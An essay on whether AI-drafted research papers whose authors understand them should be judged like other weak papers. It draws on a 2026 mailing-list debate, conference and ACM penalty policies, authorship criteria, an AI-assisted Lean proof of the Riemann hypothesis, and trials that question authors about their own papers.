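# Should AI-written research papers that their authors fully understand be judged like any other weak paper?

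## What is being asked, and how did the question arise?

Researchers now often have a language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT and Claude, write some or all of the sentences in their papers. This practice, AI drafting, differs from copy-editing, in which the software only corrects sentences that a person wrote. The authors submit the paper under their own names to a journal or conference, where other researchers in the field review it. Some editors and reviewers hold that such a paper should be judged on its quality, like any other submission, provided its authors understand it and take responsibility for it. Others object to how the paper was produced, because its authors never properly read it, hid the AI's part in it, or let a machine write it at all.

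Both views appeared in March 2026 on the Types Forum, a mailing list for programming language researchers. On 16 March, Stephanie Balzer (2026) opened a thread titled *AI-generated conference submissions*. She had several times received papers to review that looked almost entirely AI-generated, though she had no proof. They were "generally well written, although meaningless". They included proof sketches and inference rules (premises above a horizontal line, a conclusion below it), but the parts did not form a coherent whole. She worried that reviewers, though quick to spot such papers, would still need time to confirm their suspicions and justify a rejection, and that a hurried reviewer might let one through. She asked what the community was going to do and suggested, as a first step, that authors declare whether they used AI and what for, and that conferences set limits on its use.

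Klaus Ostermann (2026), of the University of Tübingen, replied in the same thread the next day. He thought a ban looked like a losing battle, since AI would soon play a part in any serious text. Like Balzer, he did not want low-quality papers to waste reviewers' time. But he saw no scientific reason to care how an excellent paper was produced: "all that matters is that it is excellent."

Alcides Fonseca (2026) then asked the list how they would treat a submission that acknowledged using language models to generate the code for the experiments, analyse the results and produce the manuscript. Fonseca asked whether chairs would reject it before review, and whether reviewers would write a different review or trust the claims less. Fonseca thought that the admission should make no difference and that conferences should not ask for it. Fonseca also thought that AI might sometimes even be grounds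 for more trust, because it lets authors produce machine-checked proofs in a reasonable time. Fonseca would rather have each paper list which author was responsible for what, as many life-science publications do.

Not everyone on the list agreed. Théo Winterhalter (2026) replied that using a language model currently makes any text look unserious, and that clumsy English had worked well enough for years. Jeremy Gibbons (2026) recommended a story by Borges in which a man writes *Don Quixote* again, word for word, three centuries after Cervantes, and produces a different work, because the context in which someone writes a text is part of its meaning. Vladi Sassone (2026) saw the problem as practical, not moral, and said the system breaks down once verifying a paper takes longer than producing it.

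Balzer was discussing nonsensical papers she had in front of her, while Ostermann was imagining excellent ones. Few people would publish the nonsense, and Ostermann's principle is most attractive when the paper is superb. The harder case is a machine-written paper that makes sense and that its authors can defend, but that is not very good.

### What happens to a weak paper

Many papers first appear on a preprint server, a public archive that posts them without peer review. The largest of these in the sciences, arXiv, relies on volunteers who quickly check that a submission fits its subject area and is likely to interest researchers. According to *Volunteer Moderators*, a page on the archive's site, a moderator who sees no problem does nothing and the paper is posted. SocArXiv, a similar archive for the social sciences, says in its *Moderation Policy* that it does not judge the quality of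 research. A weak paper can therefore be posted without anyone having assessed its argument.

Conferences and journals do assess it. ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, is one of the main machine learning conferences, and its 2027 calendar is typical of the larger ones. Authors had to submit by 16 September 2026. The chairs then reject some papers without sending them to reviewers, which is called desk rejection. A main text longer than nine pages is enough for this, as is any detail that reveals who the authors are. Reviewers read the remaining papers without knowing the authors' names. ICLR released the reviews on 29 October, and authors had until 11 November to respond and revise. The reviewers then conferred in private with the area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee them, before the decisions due on 9 December. Journals follow much the same order,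 with an editor in place of the chairs and more room for a second or third round of revision.

A weak paper that goes through this process is rejected with reasons, and nobody opens an inquiry into why it fell short. ICLR lets its authors submit it elsewhere afterwards, "modified or not". They lose some months, and ICLR makes their names public along with the paper and its reviews. Most authors at such a conference have the same experience. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) uses an acceptance rate of 27.4% for ICLR 2026 in its simulations.

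A reviewer's reasons for rejecting a paper need not be long. Jonathan Aldrich (2026), of Carnegie Mellon University, told the Types Forum that a reviewer who has established that a paper is beyond rescue may reasonably stop reading and report on the part already read. Mae Milano (2026) proposed a kindly worded form letter for papers like those Balzer described, which reviewers could send without a deep review. The letter would not mention AI, but would explain why a paper should contain no more formal notation than it needs. Both proposals save reviewers time and leave authors in the same position as any other rejection would.

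### Verdicts and sanctions

An ordinary rejection is a verdict, a judgement on the paper that leaves its authors free to submit again. A sanction is a penalty on the authors for something they did. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) publishes many of the conferences in computing, and its *Penalties for Publication Violations* (2023) sets out five levels of penalty. The first is an official warning. At the second, ACM rejects the paper without further review, or retracts it if it has already been published. The next three levels add bans of one, two and five years, during which the offender may not submit to any ACM venue or review for one. With a five-year ban, ACM also notifies the offender's employer. Sophia Drossopoulou suggested on the Types Forum that a strict five-year ban would greatly reduce the flow of AI-generated papers. Aldrich answered that a ban of that length can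 end the career of someone who publishes mainly with ACM.

Rejections and penalties also rest on different evidence. Balzer could recommend rejecting a meaningless paper without knowing who or what had written it, because the fault was in the text. ACM imposes a penalty only after its ethics committee has investigated and reached a finding about the people involved. A ban also goes further than a rejection, because it excludes the offender's next paper, however good it is.

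A sanction and an ordinary rejection differ in their reasons, but they can look alike in practice because conferences use desk rejection for both. In 2026 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) desk-rejected 497 papers, about 2% of its submissions, for reasons unrelated to their contents. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) records that the papers belonged to reviewers who had broken rules they had explicitly agreed to on using language models in their reviews. These rejections were sanctions. ICLR likewise counted the desk rejection of papers with extensive, undisclosed AI use among its "punitive measures" for 2026. A paper that exceeds the page limit is also desk-rejected, but with no suggestion that its authors were dishonest.

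Whether an AI-drafted paper should be judged like any other weak paper involves two questions. When reviewers reach a verdict, may they consider whether a person or a machine wrote the paper? And do its authors ever deserve a sanction, in addition to the verdict or instead of it? Ostermann's remark concerns only the verdict. Fonseca wanted reviewers to ignore who or what wrote a paper, but still wanted authors to be accountable for whatever they did with a language model, and was content for penalties to be based on that. Balzer's proposed declaration would create a duty that authors could break even if their paper was good.

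### Degrees of AI use

"AI use" can mean many things. The STM Association, the trade association of academic publishers, sorted the uses of AI in preparing a manuscript into nine activities in its September 2025 *Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation*. It separated language editing, which refines text "written primarily by humans", from drafting, which includes generating text from prompts and significantly expanding or rewriting existing text. Translation, finding references, drawing graphs of results, and presenting AI-generated material as real data each have their own category. A researcher can cross from editing to drafting without noticing, because a model asked to make a paragraph read better, rather than just fix its grammar, may return new sentences.

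The publishers' list covers only the manuscript, and AI may also do the research. Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Researcher*, describe five levels for mathematics and machine learning:

| Level | What the AI does | What the researcher does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, classical | Nothing | Everything |
| 1, consultant | Answers particular questions | Asks, and weighs the answers |
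| 2, typist | Generates code and text but runs nothing | Reviews each output and decides |
| 3, collaborator | Carries out a task, runs the code and corrects it | Reviews the result and sets the next task |
| 4, research associate | Runs a loop of experiments for hours or days and writes up a report | Steers and audits |

Their longest session at level 4 ran for over 20 hours, but even at that level they expect the researcher to verify the results rigorously and decide what deserves publication. Other systems skip most of that human review. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveys several that go from idea to finished manuscript on their own. One of them, The AI Scientist, produced complete papers for about $15 each, and another, FARS, produced 100 papers in 228 continuous hours.

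Authors at a leading conference now report uses across most of this range. Leysen and colleagues read the AI-use statements of 160 papers submitted to ICLR 2027 and sorted the papers by the most that AI had done in each. AI had helped only with the text and similar tasks in 61 papers, had also helped with code in 37, had contributed to the ideas, analysis or proofs in another 37, and had done research work largely on its own in 24. The remaining paper mentioned AI only as part of its method. None reported using no AI. The statements are often vague, so these counts don't show how many of the papers contain text drafted by AI. For example, "assist with writing this paper" could mean polishing a few sentences or composing most of them, and Leysen and colleagues placed every ambiguous statement at the lowest level it could mean.

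Using AI to write a paper is different from using it to do the research. A scientist may run every experiment by hand and have a model write the paper, or may write every sentence alone after an agent has run the experiments. In Fonseca's hypothetical paper, AI does both the research and the writing, which makes it a harder test than a paper that AI only drafted.

### Four test cases

Four cases, all of them papers that AI drafted, help to keep the issues apart.

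1. The authors have checked the whole paper and understand all of it, and they say that AI drafted it.
2. The authors have checked and understood the paper just as thoroughly, but they do not disclose the AI drafting.
3. The authors do not understand the text, but it is sound.
4. Nobody checked the text, and it contains errors or hallucinated references, which are citations to works that do not exist.

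Here, checking a paper means reading it and verifying its claims, data, proofs and references before submission. Understanding it means being able to explain and defend what it says, and why it holds, without the AI's help. Authors can do either without the other. For example, they can confirm a proof they cannot explain by using a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq, a program that verifies each step of a formal proof.

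Case 1 is the closest to an ordinary weak paper, the kind competent people write when their result is small or their experiments are thin. The two differ only in who wrote the sentences. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* includes a model statement that would suit Case 1. Authors list the tasks for which they used AI, declare "We have reviewed all AI-assisted work", describe how they checked it and accept responsibility for the content. The statement has no line about understanding. Case 1 papers can still be wrong, as papers by careful people sometimes are. Jon Sterling (2026) told the Types Forum that he had to retract his first submission to POPL, a leading conference on programming languages, because of a serious mathematical error. He then learned Rocq and used it to state and prove the result he had intended. Nobody in the thread suggested that he deserved a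 penalty.

The text in case 2 may be identical, so any difference in treatment has to come from the authors' silence about using AI. The closest human-written equivalent is a paper drafted by an unacknowledged hired writer. Whether the silence breaks a rule depends on the venue and the date. The same omission could have violated ACM's policy in March and been permissible that summer. At the time of the thread, as Aldrich pointed out, ACM required authors to disclose any AI help beyond grammar checking. By June it had dropped that requirement for writing but kept it for AI used in the research itself, as *ACM's New AI Policy Is Almost Right* (2026) describes.

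In case 3, the word "weak" may not fit, since the paper could be correct and even important. A reviewer who looks only at quality would have no grounds to object. Sterling still considered it a severe breach of ethics to submit work that one knows one does not understand. His phrase for doing so when the work is correct was "the senseless transmission of sensible things". People could do this before language models, for instance by copying a derivation from a textbook without following it. Milano objected that the boundaries of this case are unclear. Some students come from programmes that never required them to defend their formal work. Others mistakenly believe that they understand it, and would sincerely claim to be in case 1.

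Balzer's submissions look most like case 4, though she could not know what their authors had checked. Few would dispute that a paper full of errors should fail, whoever wrote it, but people disagree about the sanction. People also carelessly get page numbers and titles wrong, but a person who misremembers a reference usually had a real one in mind. Sterling argued that nobody sends "lies and fabrications" to a conference by accident. But the students Milano had in mind were not trying to deceive anyone. They knew that papers in the field contain a dense section of symbols, so they generated one they could not really read and hoped they had made a contribution. Carelessness, even without intent, is enough to incur ACM's second level of penalty.

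## Must authors have read, checked and understood every part of a paper?

Someone who asks authors to stand behind an AI-drafted paper may want them to have written the text, read it, verified what it says, or understood it. Authors can easily meet one of these demands without meeting the others. A supervisor, for example, can read a student's proof closely without having written a line of it or tested every step. In case 3, where the text is sound but its authors do not understand it, they may have met every demand except the last. Whether they did anything wrong depends on whether authors owe it to their readers to understand what they publish.

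### What the rules require

The most widely accepted criteria for authorship are older than ChatGPT and come from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). Many fields outside medicine follow them or something similar. Hurshman, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Authorship Without Writing*, a philosophical essay on AI drafting, set out the four criteria, all of which an author must meet:

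1. a substantial contribution to the conception or design of the work, or to gathering, analysing or interpreting its data;
2. "drafting the work or reviewing it critically for important intellectual content";
3. final approval of the version that the journal publishes;
4. agreement to be accountable for all aspects of the work, so that questions about the accuracy or integrity of any part are investigated and resolved.

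ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* adds duties for text that a model produced. Together the two documents treat the four demands quite differently.

| Demand | In any paper | In AI-generated text |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Not required, since critical review will do instead | Not required |
| Reading | Required of anyone who did not draft the text, at least for its important content | Required: authors should "carefully review and edit" it |
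| Verifying | Authors must see that questions about any part get an answer, but need not each verify every part beforehand | Required in effect, because the output may be wrong, incomplete or biased |
| Understanding | Not mentioned, though critical review takes some | Not mentioned |

The fourth criterion comes closest to requiring understanding, but it concerns what happens after someone raises a doubt. An author who cannot explain a lemma can still promise to look into it, and can retract the paper if the lemma turns out to be false.

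Some journal editors expect more than the written rules require, so a paper might satisfy the rules and still fail these editors' test. *Generative AI in Publishing* (Yan, Glickman and colleagues, 2026) is an edited account of an August 2026 panel where five editors from statistical and medical journals discussed AI. They cared less about how much text a model had generated than about whether the named authors understood the work, had verified it, had made an identifiable intellectual contribution and could answer for every claim. Paul Albert, who co-edits *Statistics in Medicine*, compared AI to a research assistant whose output the researcher has to understand. The panellists were not stating their journals' official positions.

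Accountability is also why the rules bar AI systems from authorship. ICMJE says that chatbots "cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity, and originality of the work". *When disclosure rules are not enough* (Mirończuk, 2026) reports that the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals on misconduct, takes a position consistent with this. In Balzer's thread on the Types Forum, Martin Lester said that submission rules in computing also barred AI co-authors. A penalty such as the ACM's five-year ban would have no effect on a language model. Hurshman and colleagues similarly observe that a system without interests cannot benefit from credit or suffer from blame.

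The AI's contribution may still be large. An audience member asked the statistics editors who should get the credit if a powerful system produced correct and creative research. Two of them, Lan Wang and Minge Xie, conceded that AI might eventually do a major share of the intellectual work, and that current authorship rules cannot reflect this. Wang distinguished making an intellectual contribution from being able to approve a submission and accept responsibility for it, so an AI could do the first and still not qualify as an author.

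### Is it wrong to submit sound text one does not understand?

Jon Sterling thought so. In Balzer's thread, he argued that the fault lies in what authors know when they submit. He was describing authors who include a passage they cannot follow because papers in their field usually contain one like it. He considered it "almost entirely irrelevant" whether the passage makes sense. He would very firmly reprimand any student of his who did this, and he found it hard to think of a valid argument against his view.

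Sterling did not explain why soundness makes so little difference, but one possible reason is that readers take a paper as testimony from people who had grounds for what they wrote. An author who cannot follow a proof, and has no other evidence for it, has no such grounds. They would have submitted a false proof just as readily, so it is luck that this one is correct. Similarly, a doctor who signs prescriptions without looking at them does something wrong even on a day when every dose is right. The author also leaves reviewers to find out whether the proof holds without help from anyone who knows why it should.

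Mae Milano was more forgiving of students whose programmes never asked them to defend formal work, and of those who wrongly think they understand it. Milano compared a student from such a programme to a programmer who keeps adding code until it compiles and most of the tests pass, and who usually cannot say why a given line is there. Milano called students who overrate their understanding "wildly unprepared" for a reviewer's questions. Milano had met these students mainly on international master's programmes, and most wanted to reach them.

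Sterling's argument is about people who know that they have not understood, so it doesn't cover students who overrate themselves. It does cover the student who resembles the programmer, but that student may not know that anyone disapproves. So the reply mainly affects how much blame the students deserve. Milano agreed that understanding is the standard of the field and wanted to hold every submitter to it, but allowed that for some it is a real change in how they think about their work. Neither Sterling nor Milano wanted the students' papers at the conference. They disagreed about what should happen to the students afterwards, where Milano's distinction matters a good deal because the ACM penalises carelessness as well as deceit. A reprimand from a supervisor is a very different response from a formal finding of misconduct when a student has misunderstood what a proof section is for.

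Understanding is also hard to use as a rule because students can mistakenly feel competent. Authors can usually tell whether they have read a page and can list what they did to verify it, but they are much less reliable judges of whether they understand it. A declaration of understanding would catch a cynical student who is honest enough not to sign, but a student who wrongly believes they understand the paper would sign it.

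### Papers that no one person masters

Taken literally, Sterling's principle seems to forbid much ordinary collaboration. Lester raised this point in the thread. He thought it fine for a corresponding author to submit a co-author's proof without checking or understanding it, so long as the author trusts the co-author's honesty and judgement. Someone who discusses ideas with an AI every day may come to see it as that sort of colleague, particularly a student, to whom it may seem about as knowledgeable as other students. Lester asked why a graduate student may rely on another student's work but not on an AI's, and what exactly makes the two cases different. He did not condone submitting AI-generated content that nobody had checked or understood.

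Michael Shulman, a mathematician at the University of San Diego, answered that the "you" in Sterling's phrase is plural. He argued that a paper's authors can say they collectively understand it as long as each part is understood by at least one of them. In his view, an AI adds nothing to this collective understanding because it cannot take responsibility and so cannot be an author. Students who think they needn't understand the material because the AI does should, he said, be corrected "gently and firmly".

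Shulman's standard requires each part of a paper to have at least one author who understands it, whereas an individual standard requires every author to understand every part. The two differ greatly for a team of ten, but they are the same for one person working alone with an AI, who must understand everything, including the statistics or the proof that a human colleague would otherwise have covered. Hurshman and colleagues reach much the same conclusion from the accountability rules, since a sole author may have to vouch for every part if the model cannot be held accountable for its share.

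Large collaborations show why only the collective standard is workable. Hurshman and colleagues mention a 2021 paper in *Anaesthesia* on modelling COVID-19 vaccination, which has more than 15,000 co-authors, the record for a research article. Many of them collected data in hospitals around the world. An individual standard would absurdly make nearly all of them guilty of a serious breach. The philosopher Neil Levy, whose argument both Hurshman and colleagues and Mirończuk discuss, goes further. He says that in much of medical research, nobody can answer for the whole paper, not even the senior author. He concludes that journals cannot exclude AI from authorship simply because it can't answer for the whole paper either.

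Levy's observation is a problem for the idea that each author answers for the whole paper. It is less of a problem for Shulman's version, because someone can answer for each part even if nobody on the team has mastered the whole. If a reviewer questions the regression, the statistician replies, and a statistician who made up the data loses their career. A language model will also give a long, fluent reply about its regression, but that explanation comes from the same source as the analysis in doubt, and nobody faces consequences if both are wrong.

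Under the collective standard, ten authors could each understand one part of a paper without any of them understanding how the parts support the conclusion. Balzer's suspect submissions had roughly this defect. Albert told the statistics panel that he, too, was seeing more papers whose parts did not fit together, though he could not say whether AI was the cause. Someone therefore has to understand the whole argument. In a large team this is usually the senior author, who need not be able to repeat every analysis but has to know what each contributes and have good reason to trust whoever did it.

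### Authors who write nothing

Hurshman and colleagues base their case for AI drafting on the fact that senior authors often write none of the text. They imagine two professors, Smith and Jones. Smith gives a junior researcher called Charlie the idea for a thesis, a rough structure and some representative citations. Charlie writes a draft, Smith criticises it, Charlie revises it, and Smith checks the result and signs as senior author. Jones does the same with a language model instead of Charlie. Smith is an author under the ICMJE criteria, and Jones has contributed everything that Smith did, so Jones is an author too.

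The conclusion holds only for a person who does what Jones does:

- supplies the main idea, the outline of the argument and some of the literature;
- evaluates the draft critically and directs its revision;
- reviews the final version for the quality of its argument, the accuracy of its citations and whether it contributes anything to the field, and approves it;
- takes responsibility for the whole.

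Jones also discloses what the AI did, because readers would otherwise credit her with more than she contributed. On this account, someone who skips the review is not an author. Hurshman and colleagues think Jones will probably have to work harder than Smith, since a human Charlie can usually be trusted not to make stupid mistakes. They find it paradoxical that a careful Jones may be more of an author than Smith.

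One could reply that Smith isn't an author either. Hurshman and colleagues answer that authorship in research is a technical notion, and that requiring authors to write some of the words would deny authorship to thousands of people on the vaccination paper alone. They grant that literature is different, since finding the words is a large part of a poet's work. One could also object that Smith, unlike Jones, trains a young researcher. They agree that this is a loss and that journals might discourage AI drafting because of it, but it has no bearing on what Jones contributed to her paper. They conclude that either Jones is an author or the criteria need changing, in which case many people who now sign papers would lose their claim to authorship.

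The analogy works well for the writing, but it depends on a person having supplied the idea, and some authors now leave much of the research to AI as well. In *The author as reporter of research advancing AI output*, on the *Journal of Medical Ethics* blog, the philosopher Shane Ryan (2026) argues that a scholar who submits an AI-generated text as its author makes a false or at least very misleading claim. In his view, disclosing the source does not fix this, because the scholar did not do the research. He still wants journals to publish such work, in a new category called the Research-Discovery Report. The scholar would be the author of a report on what the AI found, would submit the prompts and other records, and would check whatever is easy to check, including the references. That is considerably less than Sterling demands, since a reporter can describe a discovery accurately without being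 able to defend all of it.

*Authorship and ChatGPT* (van Woudenberg, Ranalli and Bracker, 2024) takes a more conservative view of authorship. It argues that the chatbot is not an author because it cannot perform speech acts such as asserting or promising, has no knowledge, beliefs or intentions of the relevant kind, and cannot take responsibility for its texts. Although this claim is about ChatGPT, it also makes Jones's position more demanding. If the model asserts nothing, a paper it drafted contains no assertions until a person makes them. Hurshman and colleagues consider a similar objection and reply that Jones makes the text her own when she assents to it as an expression of what she wants to say.

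That reply succeeds only if Jones knows what the text means. A person can believe on somebody's word that a sentence is true without understanding it, as a child might believe that E = mc². That is enough to repeat the sentence, but hardly enough to offer it to other specialists as one's own finding. An author who does not understand a passage is in a poor position to assert it, and on the conservative view nobody else is available to do so. That view therefore matters for human authors as well as machines, and it provides some of the support that Sterling's argument lacked.

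Mirończuk, in a paper published in October 2026, turns this into a standard for particular claims. Authorial warrant is a contributor's capacity to understand, justify and defend the claims within their own contribution. Like Shulman's standard, it applies locally, so nobody needs warrant for the whole paper. In practice, a contributor must be able to reconstruct the reasoning behind a claim without treating the model's output as sufficient justification. Neither approving the final text nor controlling its design is enough by itself. But a contributor need not be able to produce the result from scratch, so someone who can follow a proof but would never have found it could still meet the standard.

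How much a use of AI puts warrant at risk depends on what the researcher does with the output. Using a model to list possibly relevant papers is routine if the author assesses each one and does not assume that the list is complete. If the author uses the list to determine which evidence counts, they have handed part of the judgement to the model and need to be able to justify the selection. The same prompt can lead to either use. Mirończuk's account fits case 3 better than the ICMJE criteria do, because it explains what is missing when authors have read, approved and accepted responsibility for a text that they could not defend. But the proposal is conceptual, and Mirończuk acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether the suggested ways of assessing warrant are effective or fair.

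### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

A case closely resembling Case 3 arose on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points at which the Riemann zeta function equals zero, which help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Alpöge published a note about the discovery and 17 million lines of code for the proof assistant Lean, but no conventional paper.

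The proof is correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof the day after the proof was released. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the intended statement, and several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, had accepted it. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that all 175,187 modules compiled without an error and that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms.

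At the statistics panel, Albert worried that an AI used to check a proof might repeat the mistake of the AI that wrote it. That worry does not apply here, because a proof checker is not a language model and applies fixed rules to each step. But it cannot check whether a line of code correctly states the Riemann hypothesis, and a mistake there would have produced a valid proof of something else. The Lean and Mathlib communities relied on people to check the statement. It was already part of Mathlib, the shared library of formal mathematics on which the proof depends, and experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted it. People therefore had to understand one short definition to certify the result, but did not have to understand the proof.

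Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes at length a note in which Alpöge divides the work fairly clearly between himself and Claude. He had been trying to combine two quite different ideas that both appeared in a simplified "toy" setting, and he guided the search to a comparable situation for the real problem. Then, he writes, "Claude began to leave me in awe". He could say where the argument came from. Stepanov had used a similar method on an analogue of the hypothesis, in a setting where a function can vanish several times at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to this repeated vanishing, so the proof imitates it with a long chain of theta lifts, a construction from the theory of automorphic forms. Claude suggested that the length of the chain should be the square root of X for a sum of length X. Alpöge expected that line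 alone to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

This account shows that Alpöge grasped the strategy and could tell which step was surprising. It does not show that he had mastered the details, and his later posts suggest that he had not. He had first said that a written version would run to over 250,000 pages and that it would be inappropriate to post such "slop". Three days after the release, he said that this figure was a joke. The real figure was 60,000, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge wrote that he could not produce anything readable anyway, that he "really was yoloing a lot in there" and that he would bet most of it was unnecessary, which suggests that he did not know which parts the proof needed. The posts are flippant, so they are limited evidence. But the timeline in his note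 begins on 6 October, and he would have had to read more than 1,300 pages a day to finish 60,000 by the release.

By Mirończuk's test, Alpöge could justify the claim that the theorem is true, since the checkers' acceptance is independent of anything Claude wrote. He could also explain the overall approach. But he probably had no warrant for many of the steps in between, and he cannot have given the whole text the critical review that Hurshman and colleagues require of Jones.

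For some purposes this hardly matters. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, points out that hundreds of papers and books explore what would follow if the Riemann hypothesis were true. Their authors can now treat those consequences as proven without reading any of the Lean code. But mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true, and wanted a proof largely for what it would teach them. Terence Tao said in March that people prize such problems partly because a solution should require a new type of mathematics or a new link between two areas. In late November, Williams judged the proof too long and too rough for anyone to say whether it contains either. A certificate establishes that the argument works, but somebody has to understand why it works to use it on another problem.

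When the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, they said they looked forward to work that would explain its ideas. On 25 November a 76,000-line version appeared, less than a two-hundredth of the original length, and Michael Rubinstein confirmed that one too with computer checks. The shorter proof made the theorem no more certain, but it gave people a better chance of finding out how the argument works. When Jack Thorne spoke about the proof in Cambridge, the lecture theatre was packed, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Alpöge had taken more trouble over an earlier result about the zeta function, which Claude had found during a failed attempt to prove the hypothesis. Anthropic describes how he and a colleague, Ralph Furman, examined Claude's work to understand what was new and how it related to earlier research,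 while Claude and another member of staff produced the formal proof in parallel.

The Riemann proof is therefore an exception to Sterling's principle as he worded it, though perhaps not to the reason behind it. Alpöge released a text that he had not fully understood, but that hardly seems a severe breach of ethics. He had grounds for claiming that the theorem was true, said openly where he had not kept up with Claude, and did not present the code as an exposition he could defend line by line. Sterling's students would have had no independent grounds for their claims, and they would have let reviewers believe that they understood their own inference rules. That pretence is a large part of what is wrong in case 3. Most of this criticism does not apply to authors who say plainly which parts they cannot explain and offer some other good reason to believe those parts.

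Few authors could do this with an ordinary paper. No proof checker can confirm that an experiment measured the right thing or that an interpretation is reasonable, and even in mathematics most papers are submitted without a formal proof. Volunteers and computing time also appeared within hours because this was the best-known open problem in mathematics, and mathematicians went on to study the argument although, as Landymore reports, many resented the laborious work of dealing with unedited AI proofs. Nobody will organise anything similar for a modest result with thin experiments. It will get a few reviewers with limited time, who depend on the authors to say what a step means, concede a mistake or explain why an objection fails. If the authors cannot do this without going back to the AI, the reviewers are the first people who have had to understand the paper, and a weak paper is seldom worth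 that much of their time.

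## Can anyone tell whether authors understand their paper?

A rule that protects authors who fully understand their paper is only useful if someone can identify them. The obvious method is to ask authors about their paper. Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University, an editor-in-chief of *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), tried this at the journal in August 2026 and described the results on its blog. *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news outlet 机器之心, relays his account in detail.

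TMLR judges papers on whether the evidence supports their claims and does not reject them for lack of novelty. Its editors and reviewers are all volunteers. Its submissions had tripled over the previous year, and single-author submissions had risen to 13 times their earlier number. The editors were rejecting about 53% of papers without sending them to reviewers, up from about 6% in 2023.

### Questions to authors at TMLR

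Shah was the editor on duty from 14 to 28 August. He informally picked ten papers that were about to be desk-rejected and wrote to their authors, saying that an editor would like to talk to them before review to understand the paper better. One paper's authors withdrew it, and another author was too busy to talk. Eight made appointments, but one did not turn up. Most of the remaining seven papers had a single author. The people Shah met ranged from undergraduates to university teachers.

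He asked basic questions about each paper's problem, notation and claimed results, and detailed questions about particular technical expressions, theoretical results and experimental design choices. He got answers to all his questions about one paper. For three others, the authors could explain the general idea but struggled with the technical details. The remaining three papers each had a sole author who could not answer even the basic questions. Two of these authors seemed to understand almost nothing in their papers, and the third could not find support in the paper for several key results stated in its abstract. In one of the seven conversations, an author trying to explain a method of analysis unwittingly described p-hacking, which means adjusting an analysis until the result becomes statistically significant.

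TMLR rejected all ten papers. One author had answered every question, but Shah found a major error in a main conclusion of that paper, which the author then acknowledged. TMLR allowed that author to resubmit after correcting the error or narrowing the claim, but did not offer this for the other nine papers. So TMLR treated the one paper whose author clearly understood it like any other weak paper.

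The trial shows that some people submit papers they cannot explain at the most basic level, and that a short conversation can reveal this. It does not show how common such people are, because Shah chose only papers that the editors already meant to reject. He wanted to know whether the authors could answer for the contents, not whether AI had drafted them, and he had used a language model himself to get through the papers in time. The three papers whose authors stumbled over details are the hardest to interpret. These authors had expected a conversation, not an exam, and Shah did not ask similar questions of people who had written good papers, some of whom might also have stumbled.

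Two of the authors who failed the basic questions later sent Shah written answers. He ran them through Pangram, an AI-text detector, which rated both as entirely AI-generated. If the detector is right, take-home written questions mainly test whether authors have access to a language model.

### A supervised exam

Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues (2026), in *greCAPTCHA*, propose an exam that authors would take under supervision. Shah is one of the team. The exam measures what they call capacity to verify: the knowledge and reasoning that someone needs to assess the claims, methods and evidence behind their own contribution to a paper. An author uploads the paper and states what they contributed, and a language model writes the questions and grades the answers. The questions ask authors to:

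- pick out which of several versions of a fact the paper reports;
- explain a choice of method that the paper does not justify;
- define a concept that the paper takes for granted, and say why it matters;
- describe a realistic condition under which the method or finding would fail.

Payan and colleagues tested 31 researchers, most of them PhD students, on one of their own papers and on an unfamiliar one they had received the day before. Each test had eight questions and a 15-minute limit. Participants averaged 49.7 out of 100 on their own papers and 27.2 on the unfamiliar ones. A randomly chosen own-paper test had a higher score than a randomly chosen unfamiliar-paper test about 90% of the time. This rose to 93% without the multiple-choice questions, which participants could answer by searching the document. One participant had asked an AI to walk them through the unfamiliar paper beforehand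 and still scored 1.3 on it, compared with 51 on their own.

The exam also made mistakes, and at best it would misjudge about one in five real authors. Three participants scored lower on their own paper than on the unfamiliar one. One of them protested, "I made this myself!" when told that their account of something they had devised was wrong. Another participant scored 50.6 on an unfamiliar paper in their own research area after five minutes' preparation, close to the 53.1 they scored on their own paper. Many participants did not know how much detail the grader wanted, and twice as many disagreed with some of the grading as agreed with it.

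But some low scores were probably accurate. One participant scored zero on the background questions about their own paper and admitted to not fully understanding statistics that a mentor had helped with. Another said that researchers in their field use standard statistical methods without always knowing why. Incomplete understanding is therefore not unique to AI-drafted papers, and few authors would pass a test of whether they "fully" understand their work. A fairer standard would be whether they can explain their claims, justify their main choices and say where their argument might fail.

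The experiment compared authors with strangers, who had little reason to prepare. Someone who directed an AI for weeks and then signed the paper falls between the two, and would study before an exam that mattered. Payan and colleagues regard such preparation as a benefit, since an author who studies to pass will have learned the paper. But the exam would then show only that the author understands the paper on the day of the test, and Sterling cared about whether they understood it when they submitted it.

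### What a false reference reveals

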